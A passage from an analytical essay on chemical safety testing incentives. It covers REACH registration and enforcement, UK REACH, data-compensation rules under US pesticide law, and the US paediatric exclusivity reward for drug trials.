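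The decision concerns section 6, so it does not affect EPA's power to order tests, but it may change companies' incentives to test. National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision* concludes that EPA can no longer dismiss a company's data without a strong reason, and advises companies that plan to develop data to start earlier. A firm that expects good results therefore has more reason to test. The commentary also notes that the court treated uncertainty as relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable, so a firm that expects bad results could reasonably infer that it is safer not to test. However, the court faulted EPA for neglecting contrary studies, so the ruling may matter less for a chemical that has only one study.

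The ruling could also affect how many tests EPA can justify. Judging each use separately may require more exposure data. But Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations. EPA could order the quail test because its evaluation of 1,1,2-trichloroethane covered birds. If an evaluation leaves out a use or exposure, EPA can no longer say it needs that data to complete the evaluation.

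## The European rule that untested chemicals may not be sold

Under REACH, the EU chemicals regulation of 2006, the regulator does not have to justify each test. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making or importing a covered chemical until they have registered it. To register, a company must send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the chemical's identity, hazards and uses, whether or not ECHA has any reason to suspect the chemical is harmful.

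Earlier European law had favoured old chemicals much as TSCA did. Companies had to test a chemical introduced after September 1981 once they sold ten kilograms of it a year, but they could keep selling about 100,000 older ones untested. REACH ended that exemption in stages. It also raised the threshold for new chemicals to one tonne a year, so it requires less testing of them than the old law did.

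### What a company has to submit

The duty applies to each company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year. Polymers are exempt, and so are medicines and some other products that have their own laws. The amount of data required rises with the company's annual volume, and each volume band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Annual volume | Main tests added | Deadline for older chemicals |
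|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne (Annex VII) | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, gene mutation in bacteria, acute oral toxicity, toxicity to water fleas and algae, biodegradability | 31 May 2018 |
| 10 tonnes (Annex VIII) | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, 28-day repeated dosing, a short reproductive screen, acute toxicity to fish | 31 May 2018 |
| 100 tonnes (Annex IX) | 90-day repeated dosing, prenatal development, long-term toxicity to water fleas and fish | 31 May 2013 |
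| 1,000 tonnes (Annex X) | Prenatal development in a second species, a full reproduction study, sometimes a cancer study | 30 November 2010 |

The 2010 deadline also covered known carcinogens in quantities of one tonne or more. New chemicals had no grace period, so companies had to register them before first selling them.

Annexes VII and VIII together roughly match the OECD screening battery. European companies must therefore provide the battery's results once a chemical reaches ten tonnes a year, while the American voluntary programme covered chemicals only from a million pounds, or about 450 tonnes. Five of the Annex VII tests cost about $74,000 in total on EPA's price list, and European laboratories charge less.

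Volume is a crude guide to danger, but a company knows its own volume without running any tests, so the rule avoids the Catch-22 in TSCA. The one exception is for older chemicals below ten tonnes, where the company must provide the full set of Annex VII tests only if predictions, or predictions combined with widespread use, suggest a hazard. The company makes that judgement itself, which brings back some of the Catch-22 for the chemicals that scientists know least about.

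### Waivers and read-across

REACH treats tests on vertebrates as a last resort and lets companies complete items in a dossier by means other than a new test, provided they explain why.

A waiver is a reason for leaving out a test. Some are obvious, since nobody needs to feed rats a substance that burns skin on contact or test whether microbes can digest an inorganic salt. Others depend on judgement, such as a claim that workers and consumers have too little contact with a chemical for a long-term study to matter.

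Read-across means inferring one chemical's hazard from test results for a similar one. Suppose the body quickly breaks a new solvent down into an alcohol that toxicologists have already studied. A company can argue that the solvent will have the same effects on the liver as the alcohol, and submit the existing study instead of a new one. To make the case properly, it has to show that the two molecules are similar, explain why the similarity should produce the same effect, and provide data that support the explanation. Here it would need evidence that the body breaks the solvent down quickly, because the intact solvent might do damage of its own.

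EPA used the same reasoning about EHA, the chemical in the 1988 case, when it cited EHA's resemblance to valproic acid. But EPA used the resemblance to justify a test, while a company under REACH usually uses one to avoid a test. A mistake by EPA would have wasted the money spent on a study, whereas a mistake by a company can leave a hazard undiscovered. The company also benefits from finding a similar chemical that is harmless. These are good reasons to demand more evidence for read-across in a dossier than for a regulator's suspicion.

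### Registration and the checks that follow

Companies that register the same substance must normally do so jointly. A lead registrant submits the hazard data, and the others rely on it and share the cost. This largely solves the problem of the five solvent makers who each wait for another to test, because none of them can sell without registering. A company may opt out of the shared data, for example because it disagrees with the choice of studies. ECHA looked at 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out and found almost all deficient, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*.

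ECHA then has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. Software does most of the checking, and since 2016 staff have also checked some entries manually. The check confirms that each required field contains a result or a justification and that the company has paid its fee. The regulation expressly bars ECHA from judging the quality of the data at this stage. In 2025 the agency received 13,978 new and updated dossiers, checked 31 per cent of them manually and issued 151 refusals, or about one for every 93 dossiers, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A company whose dossier passes gets a registration number and may sell the chemical.

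For the expensive animal studies in Annexes IX and X, a company submits a testing proposal instead of a result. ECHA publishes proposals for vertebrate tests so that others can submit existing data, and then approves, changes or rejects the test. The company can sell the chemical in the meantime, so "no data, no market" overstates the rule.

ECHA's scientists examine the quality of the data only in a compliance check, when they review whether the dossier meets the requirements. If it does not, they draft a decision that lists the missing information. The company and the member states can comment before the decision becomes final, and the company can appeal. ECHA then sets a deadline for the studies and reviews what the company submits. Member states can separately evaluate a substance that worries them and demand data beyond what the annexes require, but they now open only about seven such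 cases a year.

### What registration produced

Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reported that companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations by the last deadline in 2018. Many were for the same substances, and ECHA counted about 21,500 different chemicals, more than twenty times the number for which sponsors in the American voluntary programme claimed complete data. However, many of the European dossiers cover small volumes and contain fewer results. Companies registered an average of 361 new substances a year between 2021 and 2025, according to *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, the consultancy CIRS Group's summary of ECHA's June 2026 report.

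Nobody knows exactly how many hazards the registrations revealed. Between 2021 and 2025 the EU added or revised official hazard classifications for 202 substances, 63 of them as known or presumed causes of cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. It also added 44 substances to its list of substances of very high concern, which now has 253 entries. But regulators also classify pesticide and biocide ingredients, whose data are submitted under other laws, and earlier research had already raised concerns about some of the other substances.

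In 2025 ECHA finished its routine screening of 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes or had moved into that range. It thought that 18 of them, or 15 per cent, might need an official classification or a restriction. This makes the worked example's assumption that one chemical in ten is harmful look reasonable, though a possible need for regulation is not proof of harm. New data can also show that a chemical or group of chemicals needs no further regulation for now. ECHA reached that conclusion in all three assessments it completed in 2025 after compliance checks had produced new information.

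Registration data have also helped regulators decide which chemicals to restrict. The European Commission reported 11 new restrictions between 2022 and July 2026, with six more in their final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

The products that companies withdrew to avoid paying for data are harder to count. In 2008 companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances, nearly seven times as many as they eventually registered. But pre-registration was free, and many firms listed chemicals they never meant to sell. The Commission had expected companies to register about 30,000 substances. The shortfall of 8,500 could reflect chemicals that companies dropped, chemicals whose volumes they kept below a tonne, and an overestimate in the forecast.

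### The quality of the dossiers

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and its Environment Agency screened nearly two thousand dossiers for chemicals registered at 1,000 tonnes or more. In results published in 2015 and 2018, the share of dossiers lacking required information on at least one hazard ranged from a third to rather more than half, depending on the screening round. Many others relied on waivers or read-across that the reviewers could not quickly accept or reject. The screening probably gives a better idea of the general standard than ECHA's own checks do, because it did not single out suspicious dossiers. These chemicals also had the largest sales, and their makers could best afford the tests.

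ECHA's checks support this. In 2018 the agency asked for more information in 211 of the 286 registrations it checked, or 74 per cent, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Between 2021 and 2025 it demanded 6,693 items of information in 1,198 decisions. Most companies that register nanoforms, versions of a substance made of extremely small particles, had not supplied the required toxicity data. ECHA checks dossiers that it suspects have gaps, so the failure rate among the rest is probably lower.

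By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked about 16,100 registrations, or 23.5 per cent of the total. Its legal target was 5 per cent until 2019, when it rose to 20 per cent, according to JD Supra. But the work has slowed. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports 313 checks in 2024, covering almost 2,000 registrations. In 2025 ECHA carried out 214, covering nearly 1,200. ECHA blames changes in its teams and computer problems for missing some of its 2025 targets. At the 2025 pace, it would need more than forty years to check the remaining registrations.

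In 2025 ECHA also issued 208 final requests for data. Some of these may have come from checks completed the year before, so the figure does not show how many of the 214 checks in 2025 found a deficiency. ECHA judged 70 per cent of the replies it received in 2025 to be sufficient. The other 30 per cent were still inadequate after a check, a formal decision and a deadline. Some companies have until February 2030 to deliver the studies that ECHA requested in 2025. If such a company registered its chemical in 2010, it will have sold it for almost twenty years before the missing data arrive.

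Some of this is neglect rather than strategy. Companies must update their dossiers when they learn something new or their volumes change, but many do not. In *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*, Hammon reported that a study commissioned by ECHA found that some companies did not know about this duty, were unsure who was responsible for it or lacked the staff. Guidance and reminders can help with such neglect, but they will do little about a company that has calculated that a weak dossier is cheaper than a test.

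### The incentive to submit a poor dossier

In the worked example, a firm that needs real test results before it can sell will test, and expects to earn 16. If it can instead get a registration number for 0.5 with an uninformative dossier of waivers and weak read-across, it earns 20, minus 0.5 for the dossier and an expected 0.5 in damages, which leaves 19. Society then gains 9.5, slightly less than if the firm had sold the chemical with no dossier, and much less than the 16 from real testing.

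The firm will test only if it expects a poor dossier to cost it more than 3 in penalties. That depends on what happens after a dossier fails a check. The table assumes that a check always detects a poor dossier, and uses ECHA's 23.5 per cent as the chance of a check.

| Result of a failed check | Loss if caught | Expected loss at 23.5% | Chance of a check needed for the firm to test |
|---|---|---|---|
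| The firm has to test after all | 3.5 | 0.8 | 86% |
| The firm loses the right to sell halfway through the product's life | 9.75 | 2.3 | 31% |
| The firm loses the right to sell at once | 19.5 | 4.6 | 15% |

An order to supply the missing test is a weak deterrent, because it mostly returns the firm to the position it would have been in if it had tested at the start. For such orders to deter firms, ECHA would have to check almost nine dossiers in ten. The existing rate of checks would be more than enough if a failed check promptly ended sales, but it would fall a little short if revocation came halfway through the product's life. For chemicals above 100 tonnes, however, ECHA's checks had covered 34.5 per cent of substances by 2025, and at that rate even late revocation would cost the firm 3.4.

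These figures depend on their assumptions, so the comparison between the penalties matters more than the exact thresholds. ECHA looks for dossiers with gaps, so a firm with a poor one may face an above-average chance of a check. But a check may miss a weak argument, and the years it takes to get the data reduce the cost of the test in today's money. A firm might also care about a public finding that its dossier was deficient.

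### Why registration numbers are hard to withdraw

ECHA issued 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations in 2025, against an expected 150. The cases it mentions include companies that no longer exist or have stopped making the substance, and EU sanctions, none of which involves a judgement about the quality of a company's data.

ECHA grants a registration number once a dossier is complete, regardless of the quality of its studies, so the grant remains lawful even if the agency later finds the studies inadequate. European administrative law makes a lawful decision that a company has relied on harder to revoke than an unlawful one, and REACH has no clear provision for cancelling a number because a company ignored a request for data.

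Each member state sets and applies its own penalties. When a company fails to respond to a decision, ECHA notifies the national authorities, as it did in every such case in 2025. Those authorities can fine the company or stop its sales, but they may have different priorities from ECHA and fewer toxicologists.

A company can also respond with arguments instead of doing the test. ECHA asked the French refiner Esso Raffinage for a study of prenatal development in a second species, and the company argued that it did not need one. ECHA rejected the arguments in a letter to the French authorities. In a case that ended in 2021, the EU's courts held that ECHA had to assess the new material in a formal decision. This protects companies from having a good scientific argument ignored, and ECHA's judgement on read-across is open to dispute. But it also means a company can get another round of evaluation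 by submitting a new argument, while it continues to sell.

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to revoke the registration numbers of companies whose dossiers did not comply. It planned to do this as part of a revision of REACH.

### Imports without registration

A company that never registers its substances avoids even the cost of a poor dossier. Inspectors in 29 European countries made 2,603 targeted checks on imports. The results, published in December 2025, showed that about a third of the substances checked in imported mixtures, such as paints or cleaning products, lacked a required registration. Of the restricted substances checked, 16 per cent did not comply with the rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers.

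The inspectors picked goods they had reason to doubt, so a third is not an estimate for all imports. When they found a problem before release, almost all the products either stayed off the market or entered it only after the importer had corrected the fault, according to ECHA's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). Finding such goods is harder, especially now that consumers order parcels directly from sellers abroad.

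Unregistered imports also weaken other companies' incentive to comply, because a manufacturer that spends half a million euros on tests has to compete with an importer that spent nothing. European producers therefore have an interest in stricter enforcement, and the Commission and the industry have found it easier to agree on border controls than on almost anything else in the law.

### Cost, small firms and animals

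In 2003 the Commission forecast that REACH would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion directly over eleven years. That is about €77,000 for each of the 30,000 substances it expected. It put the total cost, including costs to firms that use chemicals, at €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. It suggested, as an illustration, that the health benefits might be worth €50 billion over thirty years. That estimate depends on broad assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause and how much of it regulation would prevent, so it is not enough to determine whether REACH was worth its cost.

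The average also hides the effect on small producers. A company that sells two tonnes of a speciality dye a year at €20 a kilogram would have €40,000 in revenue. The five Annex VII tests on EPA's price list might cost it between €20,000 and €40,000, and it would still have to pay for the other tests, the paperwork and ECHA's fee. Unless it can share the data with other registrants, it may be sensible to stop selling the dye.

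REACH makes some allowance for this by requiring less data at low volumes, making companies share studies on vertebrates and charging small firms lower fees. To check that firms qualify for the lower fees, ECHA verified the size of 408 companies in 2025, about a year after they had registered. From February 2027 it plans to verify a company's size before the company can claim the discount. The basic problem remains that a test costs the same whether a company sells two tonnes or two thousand.

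Industry groups also link regulation to the decline of chemical manufacturing in Europe. Importers and the local agents of foreign producers are now 81 per cent of registrants, and European manufacturers' share has fallen. That fits their claim, but high energy prices and foreign competition would produce the same trend. Importers must register too, so REACH disadvantages European producers mainly where importers evade it.

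The objection about animals is in some ways the most difficult, because better data and fewer animal tests are both reasonable aims. A strict reading of the annexes would require long studies on rats, rabbits and fish for thousands of chemicals. Read-across and computer models avoid many of these studies, and ECHA released new models in 2025 for acute oral toxicity and toxicity to aquatic life. Critics reply that companies also use these methods to excuse gaps in their data. ECHA has to review the reasoning in each case to tell good read-across from bad, which is slow. Animal welfare is a reason to replace a study with a method that provides the same information, but not to waive it without a substitute. Nor is it a reason to skip the cell and bacterial tests in the lower annexes, which need no live animals.

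### The revision that the Commission dropped

The Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH. Plans it presented in April 2025 would have limited registrations to ten years, according to Mondaq's *REACHing For Resilience*. Companies would have had to renew their dossiers to keep selling, giving ECHA a regular chance to refuse bad ones. The Commission had also considered making companies register polymers.

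The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. She said this was a time for legal certainty and that reopening REACH would not be appropriate.

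The Commission will not pursue the revision "in the current mandate", according to the Council's note of 12 June. That mandate runs until late 2029. The note is the most exact account; others describe the revision as either postponed or abandoned. A later Commission could revive the plan, but no proposal is pending.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, had pressed for this outcome and called the planned reform "absurd", according to ChemLinked's *EU Commission confirms to shelve full REACH revision*. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. But some of the industry's opponents did not want the law reopened either. Julian Schenten of the environmental law group ClientEarth told Politico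 he feared that a full revision could end in the dismantling of REACH, as reported in Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*. Parties that want weaker environmental rules had gained seats in the 2024 election and could have rewritten the text.

The Commission plans to use comitology to amend the technical parts of REACH instead of proposing a new law. In this procedure, it adopts changes with a committee of member states and without a full vote of Parliament. The changes could include simpler safety data sheets and new data requirements for hazards that the EU has recently begun to classify, such as hormone disruption. C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reports that a Commission spokesperson also promised better enforcement against non-compliant imports.

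Through comitology, the Commission can change the annexes, which list the tests, but not the articles that set out ECHA's main powers. It can therefore use this procedure to ask companies for more data, but not to create an expiry date for registrations or a general power to revoke them. On its own, a longer list of tests could make poor dossiers more attractive. If the tests in the worked example cost 3 instead of 2, honest testing would earn the firm 15, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 4 instead of 3 to deter a poor dossier. The new tests might still be worth having because they can reveal harm that the present ones miss, but more compliance checks or stronger national penalties would be needed alongside them.

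### Britain's separate register

Great Britain has had its own version of REACH since January 2021, after the United Kingdom left the EU. Northern Ireland still follows the European one. The British law kept the principle of "no data, no market", but the government let companies carry over their existing EU registrations with only basic information and has postponed the deadlines for the full data. So the regulator does not yet hold the studies that the rule is supposed to guarantee for most chemicals on the British market.

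The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), checks the dossiers for chemicals that are new to its register. It received 116 such dossiers between 2021 and 2025 and checked 51, or 44 per cent, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*. Eleven of the 51 needed more data. That is a much better result than ECHA's, but ECHA picks out dossiers it suspects are deficient, and 40 of the 51 that HSE checked were in the one-to-ten-tonne band, for which companies must provide the fewest tests.

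Most of the missing studies are already in ECHA's files. HSE cannot simply copy them because they belong to the companies that paid for them, and a British registrant that does not own a study has to buy the right to use it.

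## Ownership of safety data and payment for its use

A firm that owns its safety data can charge rivals who rely on it. These payments can spread the cost of a legally required test among the firms that use the results. In some cases, the prospect of payment can also make it worthwhile for a firm to run a study that nobody requires.

Suppose five firms sell the chemical in the worked example and a regulator demands data from all of them. If each firm runs its own test, they spend 10 in total. If one firm runs the test and all five split the cost equally, each spends 0.4.

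Firms won't run a test that nobody demands, even if they can share its cost. A firm that tests and collects 1.6 from its four rivals expects to earn 17.6, less than the 19.5 it earns by not testing. Even if the rivals paid the full 2, it would earn 18, the same as if the test were free. Rivals that don't need the data to sell their product also have no reason to pay for it.

### Exclusive use and payment under pesticide law

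EPA has to register a pesticide before anyone can sell it, and the first company to apply supplies the safety studies. A later maker of the same pesticide, called a follow-on applicant, wants to rely on those studies instead of repeating them. Before 1972 EPA seems to have let follow-on applicants do so without paying. Congress then required them to offer compensation, but it also barred EPA from using trade secrets for a rival's application without the owner's consent. EPA thought trade secrets included little beyond formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies persuaded the courts that they included safety studies too. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985).

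Congress rewrote the rules in 1978. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* sets out the current version, which has three stages:

- *Exclusive use.* For ten years after EPA first registers a new active ingredient, other applicants need the owner's permission to rely on the original studies.
- *Compensation.* For 15 years after a company submits a study, others may rely on it if they offer to pay, unless it is still in its exclusive period.
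- *Free use.* After that, anyone may rely on the study without paying. Published research and government studies are free from the start.

For example, if a company submitted a study in 2010 and EPA registered the pesticide in 2012, rivals needed the company's permission to use the study until 2022 and had to offer payment for it until 2025.

If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. EPA does not delay the rival's registration during the dispute. Neither company gains much by stalling, because a rival that ignores the arbitrator's decision loses its registration, and an owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment.

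These rules mainly divide the cost of required tests, but a 1996 amendment comes closer to a reward. A company can extend its exclusive period by one year for every three "minor uses" it adds, up to three years. Minor uses are typically on crops grown on too small a scale to repay the cost of testing. If nobody has submitted a required study, the law sometimes lets a follow-on applicant cite the gap instead of supplying the study, but a company with a new ingredient or a new use cannot do this.

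### The *Monsanto* and *Union Carbide* cases

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it submitted for its pesticides. It sued to stop EPA from releasing the data to the public or using it to assess rivals' products. The trial court blocked the 1978 rules, agreeing that they gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense."

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Justice Blackmun accepted that secret safety data can be property, which the Constitution forbids the government to take without compensation. But whether EPA had taken anything depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

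- Before 22 October 1972 the law promised nothing, so Monsanto had no right to expect secrecy.
- From then until 30 September 1978 the law promised to protect trade secrets. Using or releasing them later could be a taking if arbitration did not fully compensate Monsanto.
- From October 1978 Monsanto knew that EPA could share and release the data on the new terms, so there was no taking.

A legislature can therefore make the sharing and release of safety data a condition of sale, provided companies know the terms in advance and those terms serve a legitimate purpose. Blackmun noted that Monsanto had kept expanding its research after 1978. This suggests that the new terms had not destroyed its incentive to develop pesticides, though the evidence covers only one company over a few years.

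The 1978 rules also let members of the public ask EPA for health and safety studies, even those containing trade secrets, which weakens the objection that ownership keeps safety data from the public. A rival cannot use the studies to register a product without permission or payment. EPA may not give them to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the owner consents. This restriction makes sense because a competitor could otherwise use the studies to register a product abroad, where American data rights do not apply.

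In *Union Carbide*, thirteen large companies argued that only judges with life tenure could decide what a rival owed them for using their data. One of them, Stauffer, had been through many months of arbitration with PPG over two weedkiller ingredients, which produced 2,700 pages of transcript. Stauffer claimed that the award was some $50 million too low, but the law allowed appeals only for fraud or other misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system in July 1985. Justice O'Connor explained that Congress had turned to arbitration partly because EPA lacked the expertise to put a price on data.

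The Court did not decide whether the law was too vague about how arbitrators should set that price. Two months later, speakers at an industry meeting disagreed sharply on the question, according to a note in *Determining Compensation*. An arbitrator could charge the rival a share of what the studies cost, or a share of what it gained by entering the market without running its own studies. Stauffer's alleged shortfall was more than twice what Monsanto had spent on all the data in its case, so Stauffer was probably asking for much more than a share of the cost of the studies.

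The basis for compensation affects whether it can encourage testing. In the worked example, a firm would test voluntarily only if its rivals paid more than 3.5 in total. Payments based on cost can't reach that figure because the test costs only 2, but payments based on the rivals' gains might.

### Sharing costs under TSCA and REACH

For industrial chemicals, section 4(c) of TSCA lets a company ask for an exemption when EPA requires the same test from several companies and another is already producing the data. An exempted company owes fair reimbursement to the companies that pay for the test, generally for five years after EPA receives the results. If they cannot agree on an amount, EPA sets it, considering their market shares and the effect on competition. Companies can also settle payment among themselves by forming a consortium, as the makers of 1,1,2-trichloroethane did.

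A firm can claim reimbursement only for data produced under a test rule, order or consent agreement. It cannot charge its rivals for tests it runs on its own initiative, so section 4(c) gives firms slightly more reason to wait. If EPA orders the test and five firms share the cost, each expects to earn 17.6, compared with 16 for a firm that tested alone before anyone asked.

REACH requires more sharing, partly to avoid repeating animal tests. A company that wants to register a substance must ask for any existing study on vertebrates and may not repeat it. The owner must share the study in return for part of its cost. If negotiations fail, ECHA can let the registering company rely on the study once that company has paid a share of the cost, and the owner can pursue its claim in a national court. ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* has a section on these disputes.

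Small companies had little way of knowing whether the price of the data was reasonable. Under a regulation that took effect in January 2016, data-sharing agreements must itemize and justify the costs, according to Citeline's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties*. The agreements must also adjust each company's share when others join. If three companies split a €90,000 study and a fourth joins, each of the first three should get €7,500 back.

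REACH bars registrants from exchanging information about their sales volumes or market shares, which could help them fix prices. This makes it awkward to divide costs in proportion to sales, as TSCA allows, even though an equal split burdens the smallest seller most.

Other companies can use study summaries in their own registrations without paying once 12 years have passed since the summaries were submitted, according to REACH Online's *Data Sharing and Avoidance of Unnecessary Testing*. Summaries submitted for the 2010 deadline became free in 2022, and those submitted for the 2018 deadline will become free in 2030. The limit lowers the cost of entering old markets. It probably does little to discourage testing, because a company that wants to sell in Europe has to supply the data anyway.

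### How large a reward has to be

A firm will run a test that nobody requires only if the reward exceeds the cost of the test. In the worked example, the reward must exceed 3.5 (19.5 minus 16), which is 1.75 times the price of the test. This assumes the firm gets the reward whatever the test shows. If the reward is a longer monopoly, a firm that withdraws a harmful chemical loses it, so the extension would have to be worth at least 3.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.9.

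Firms that suspect a problem need a larger reward to test, so a modest reward gets tests mostly from the firms that are least worried about their products. A firm that puts the chance of harm at *h* expects to earn 20 − 5*h* without testing and 18 − 20*h* with it, so the reward must exceed 2 + 15*h*. A fixed reward of 4 would attract only firms that put the chance of harm below about 13 per cent. A firm that put it at 50 per cent would need more than 9.5, or more than 19 if it could earn the reward only by selling the chemical.

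Society gains 16 with the test and 10 without it, so the test is worth 6. A cash reward mostly moves money from taxpayers to the firm. A longer monopoly raises prices, so some buyers go without. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the value of those lost purchases is half the monopoly's extra profit. If the expected extra profit were 4, society would lose 2 and the test would still be worthwhile. An extra profit of 12 would cancel the test's whole benefit.

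### Extra exclusivity for testing medicines in children

No country has tried such a reward for industrial chemicals on a large scale, but the United States has used one for medicines since 1997. Companies had usually tested new drugs only in adults, so doctors had to guess the right dose for a child. Only about a quarter of approved drugs had enough data to support instructions for children on the label.

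In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told companies to review existing data and update their labels where they could. Few good studies in children followed, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. Congress then offered six more months of protection from generic competition to companies that ran the studies the FDA asked for. The FDA specifies the disease and the number, size and design of the trials in a written request. The extra six months cover all sales of the drug, including those to adults.

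Companies had responded with more than 300 studies by May 2008, which led to 148 label changes, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. By the end of 2023, companies had received the extension for 254 drugs, as Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) report in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*.

The studies often showed that doctors had been treating children wrongly. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) covers 59 drugs for which companies submitted results between 2002 and 2004, from trials that enrolled 22,991 children. The trials led to new doses for five drugs and new safety information for nine, and showed that 12 did not work in children. These groups overlap, and together they include 20 of the 59 drugs.

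### Returns that varied with sales

Li and colleagues then estimated what companies earned from the extra six months for nine of these drugs, each for a different type of illness. The table gives their estimates, in millions of dollars after tax, for the six months and for a hypothetical three months.

| Condition studied | Cost of trials | Net return, six months | Net return, three months | Result for the label |
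|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 6.9 | 507.9 | 250.5 | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | 34.7 | 242.4 | 103.8 | Not shown to work; suicide warning |
| Brittle bone disease | 7.7 | 207.8 | 100.0 | No benefit |
| Asthma and allergy | 14.3 | 178.2 | 81.9 | No concern about growth |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6.2 | 134.3 | 64.0 | Too little data to recommend use |
| Tumours resistant to treatment | 3.7 | 119.1 | 57.7 | Safety and benefit still not established |
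| Attention deficit disorder | 30.1 | 69.6 | 19.7 | Higher doses gave no added benefit |
| High blood pressure | 10.4 | 40.9 | 15.3 | New dosing information |
| Bacterial infection | 13.2 | −8.9 | −11.1 | Approved, but not for meningitis |

The return depended far more on the drug's sales than on the trials' cost or results. The maker of the reflux drug earned almost 74 times what it spent, while the maker of the antibiotic lost money. The maker of the tumour drug earned $119 million for one trial that did not change the drug's label.

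The nine drugs were not typical, since five had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the full 59. By the same method, a drug with the group's median sales of $181 million a year would bring in about $29 million after tax in six months, before discounting, against a median trial cost of about $10 million. The $29 million is probably too high, because the method counts all sales during the extension as a gain, even though a brand keeps some customers after generics arrive. If generics took 55 per cent of sales, as Sarpatwari and colleagues assume, the figure would fall to about $16 million. The estimates also leave out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for children. So the program overpaid heavily for bestsellers, but may have given companies only a modest profit on an ordinary drug.

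Congress considered cutting the extension to three months or varying it with sales. In the table, a three-month extension would still have been profitable for eight of the nine drugs. But Li and colleagues warn that companies might then stop testing products with small profits, including medicines for infections and high blood pressure that are very important for children's health. Shortening the extension only for the best-selling drugs would avoid much of this problem, though companies would argue over where to set the sales cutoff.

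Patients and insurers pay for the reward because it delays cheaper generics. For four cancer drugs, Sarpatwari and colleagues estimated that the trials cost $156 million and the extension brought in $1.24 billion in revenue, which overstates the profit. Ruxolitinib earned the most, $741 million, although the FDA did not approve it for children on the basis of the trials. The FDA approved only one of the four drugs on that basis.

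Rewarding only favourable results would be worse than rewarding every finished trial, because a company that expected bad news would then have no reason to run the trial. Learning that an antidepressant may increase suicidal thoughts in children is at least as valuable as learning that a reflux drug works. Critics could still object that the program rewards finished trials instead of useful knowledge, and rewarding companies regardless of outcome does make the quality of the FDA's written requests very important. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, describes a later study of 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. For 31 of them, at least one trial showed that the drug was safe and effective in children.

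The reward also gives companies little reason to hurry, because the extra months are added at the end of a drug's period of protection. The four cancer drugs earned their extensions between 11 and 13 years after the FDA first approved them. The trials took up some of that time, but children could have been taking the drugs throughout.

### Required studies and late results

The FDA tried to make paediatric studies compulsory in 1998, but opponents defeated its rule in court. Congress gave the agency that power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, according to *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*. The FDA can now require studies of certain new drugs, but it often lets the company start selling the drug to adults before finishing them.

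Many companies are late in finishing the pediatric studies that the U.S. FDA requires. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24 per cent on time and 55 per cent in all. More than half had received extensions, averaging 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, 92 per cent of the studies were due, but about 60 per cent were complete.

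Labels changed after an average of 5.7 years when the studies supported use in children, and after 8.3 years when they showed a lack of safety or benefit. This would fit with companies being slower to finish studies that might hurt sales. But McGonigle and colleagues could not establish why studies ran late, and trials of drugs that don't work may take longer to reach a conclusion.

The FDA has limited power to punish delay once a drug is on sale, much as ECHA struggles to withdraw a registration number. The 1997 reward largely avoids this problem because a company gets nothing until it submits the studies. But a company can ignore the reward, and the makers of drugs with low sales have the most reason to. Completion rates for the two programs are hard to compare because lists of drugs that earned the extension leave out those whose makers never tried. The requirement covers drugs whose makers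 might ignore the reward, while the reward encourages companies to study older drugs that the FDA did not require them to test.

### Why industrial chemicals are harder to reward

A drug company that finds its product does not work in children can usually go on selling it to adults, and the extra six months apply to those sales. A bad result may force the maker of an industrial chemical to withdraw it altogether, leaving no sales to protect. Drug companies face some of this risk too, because a trial in children could reveal a danger that reduces sales to all patients. Li and colleagues did not account for that possibility.

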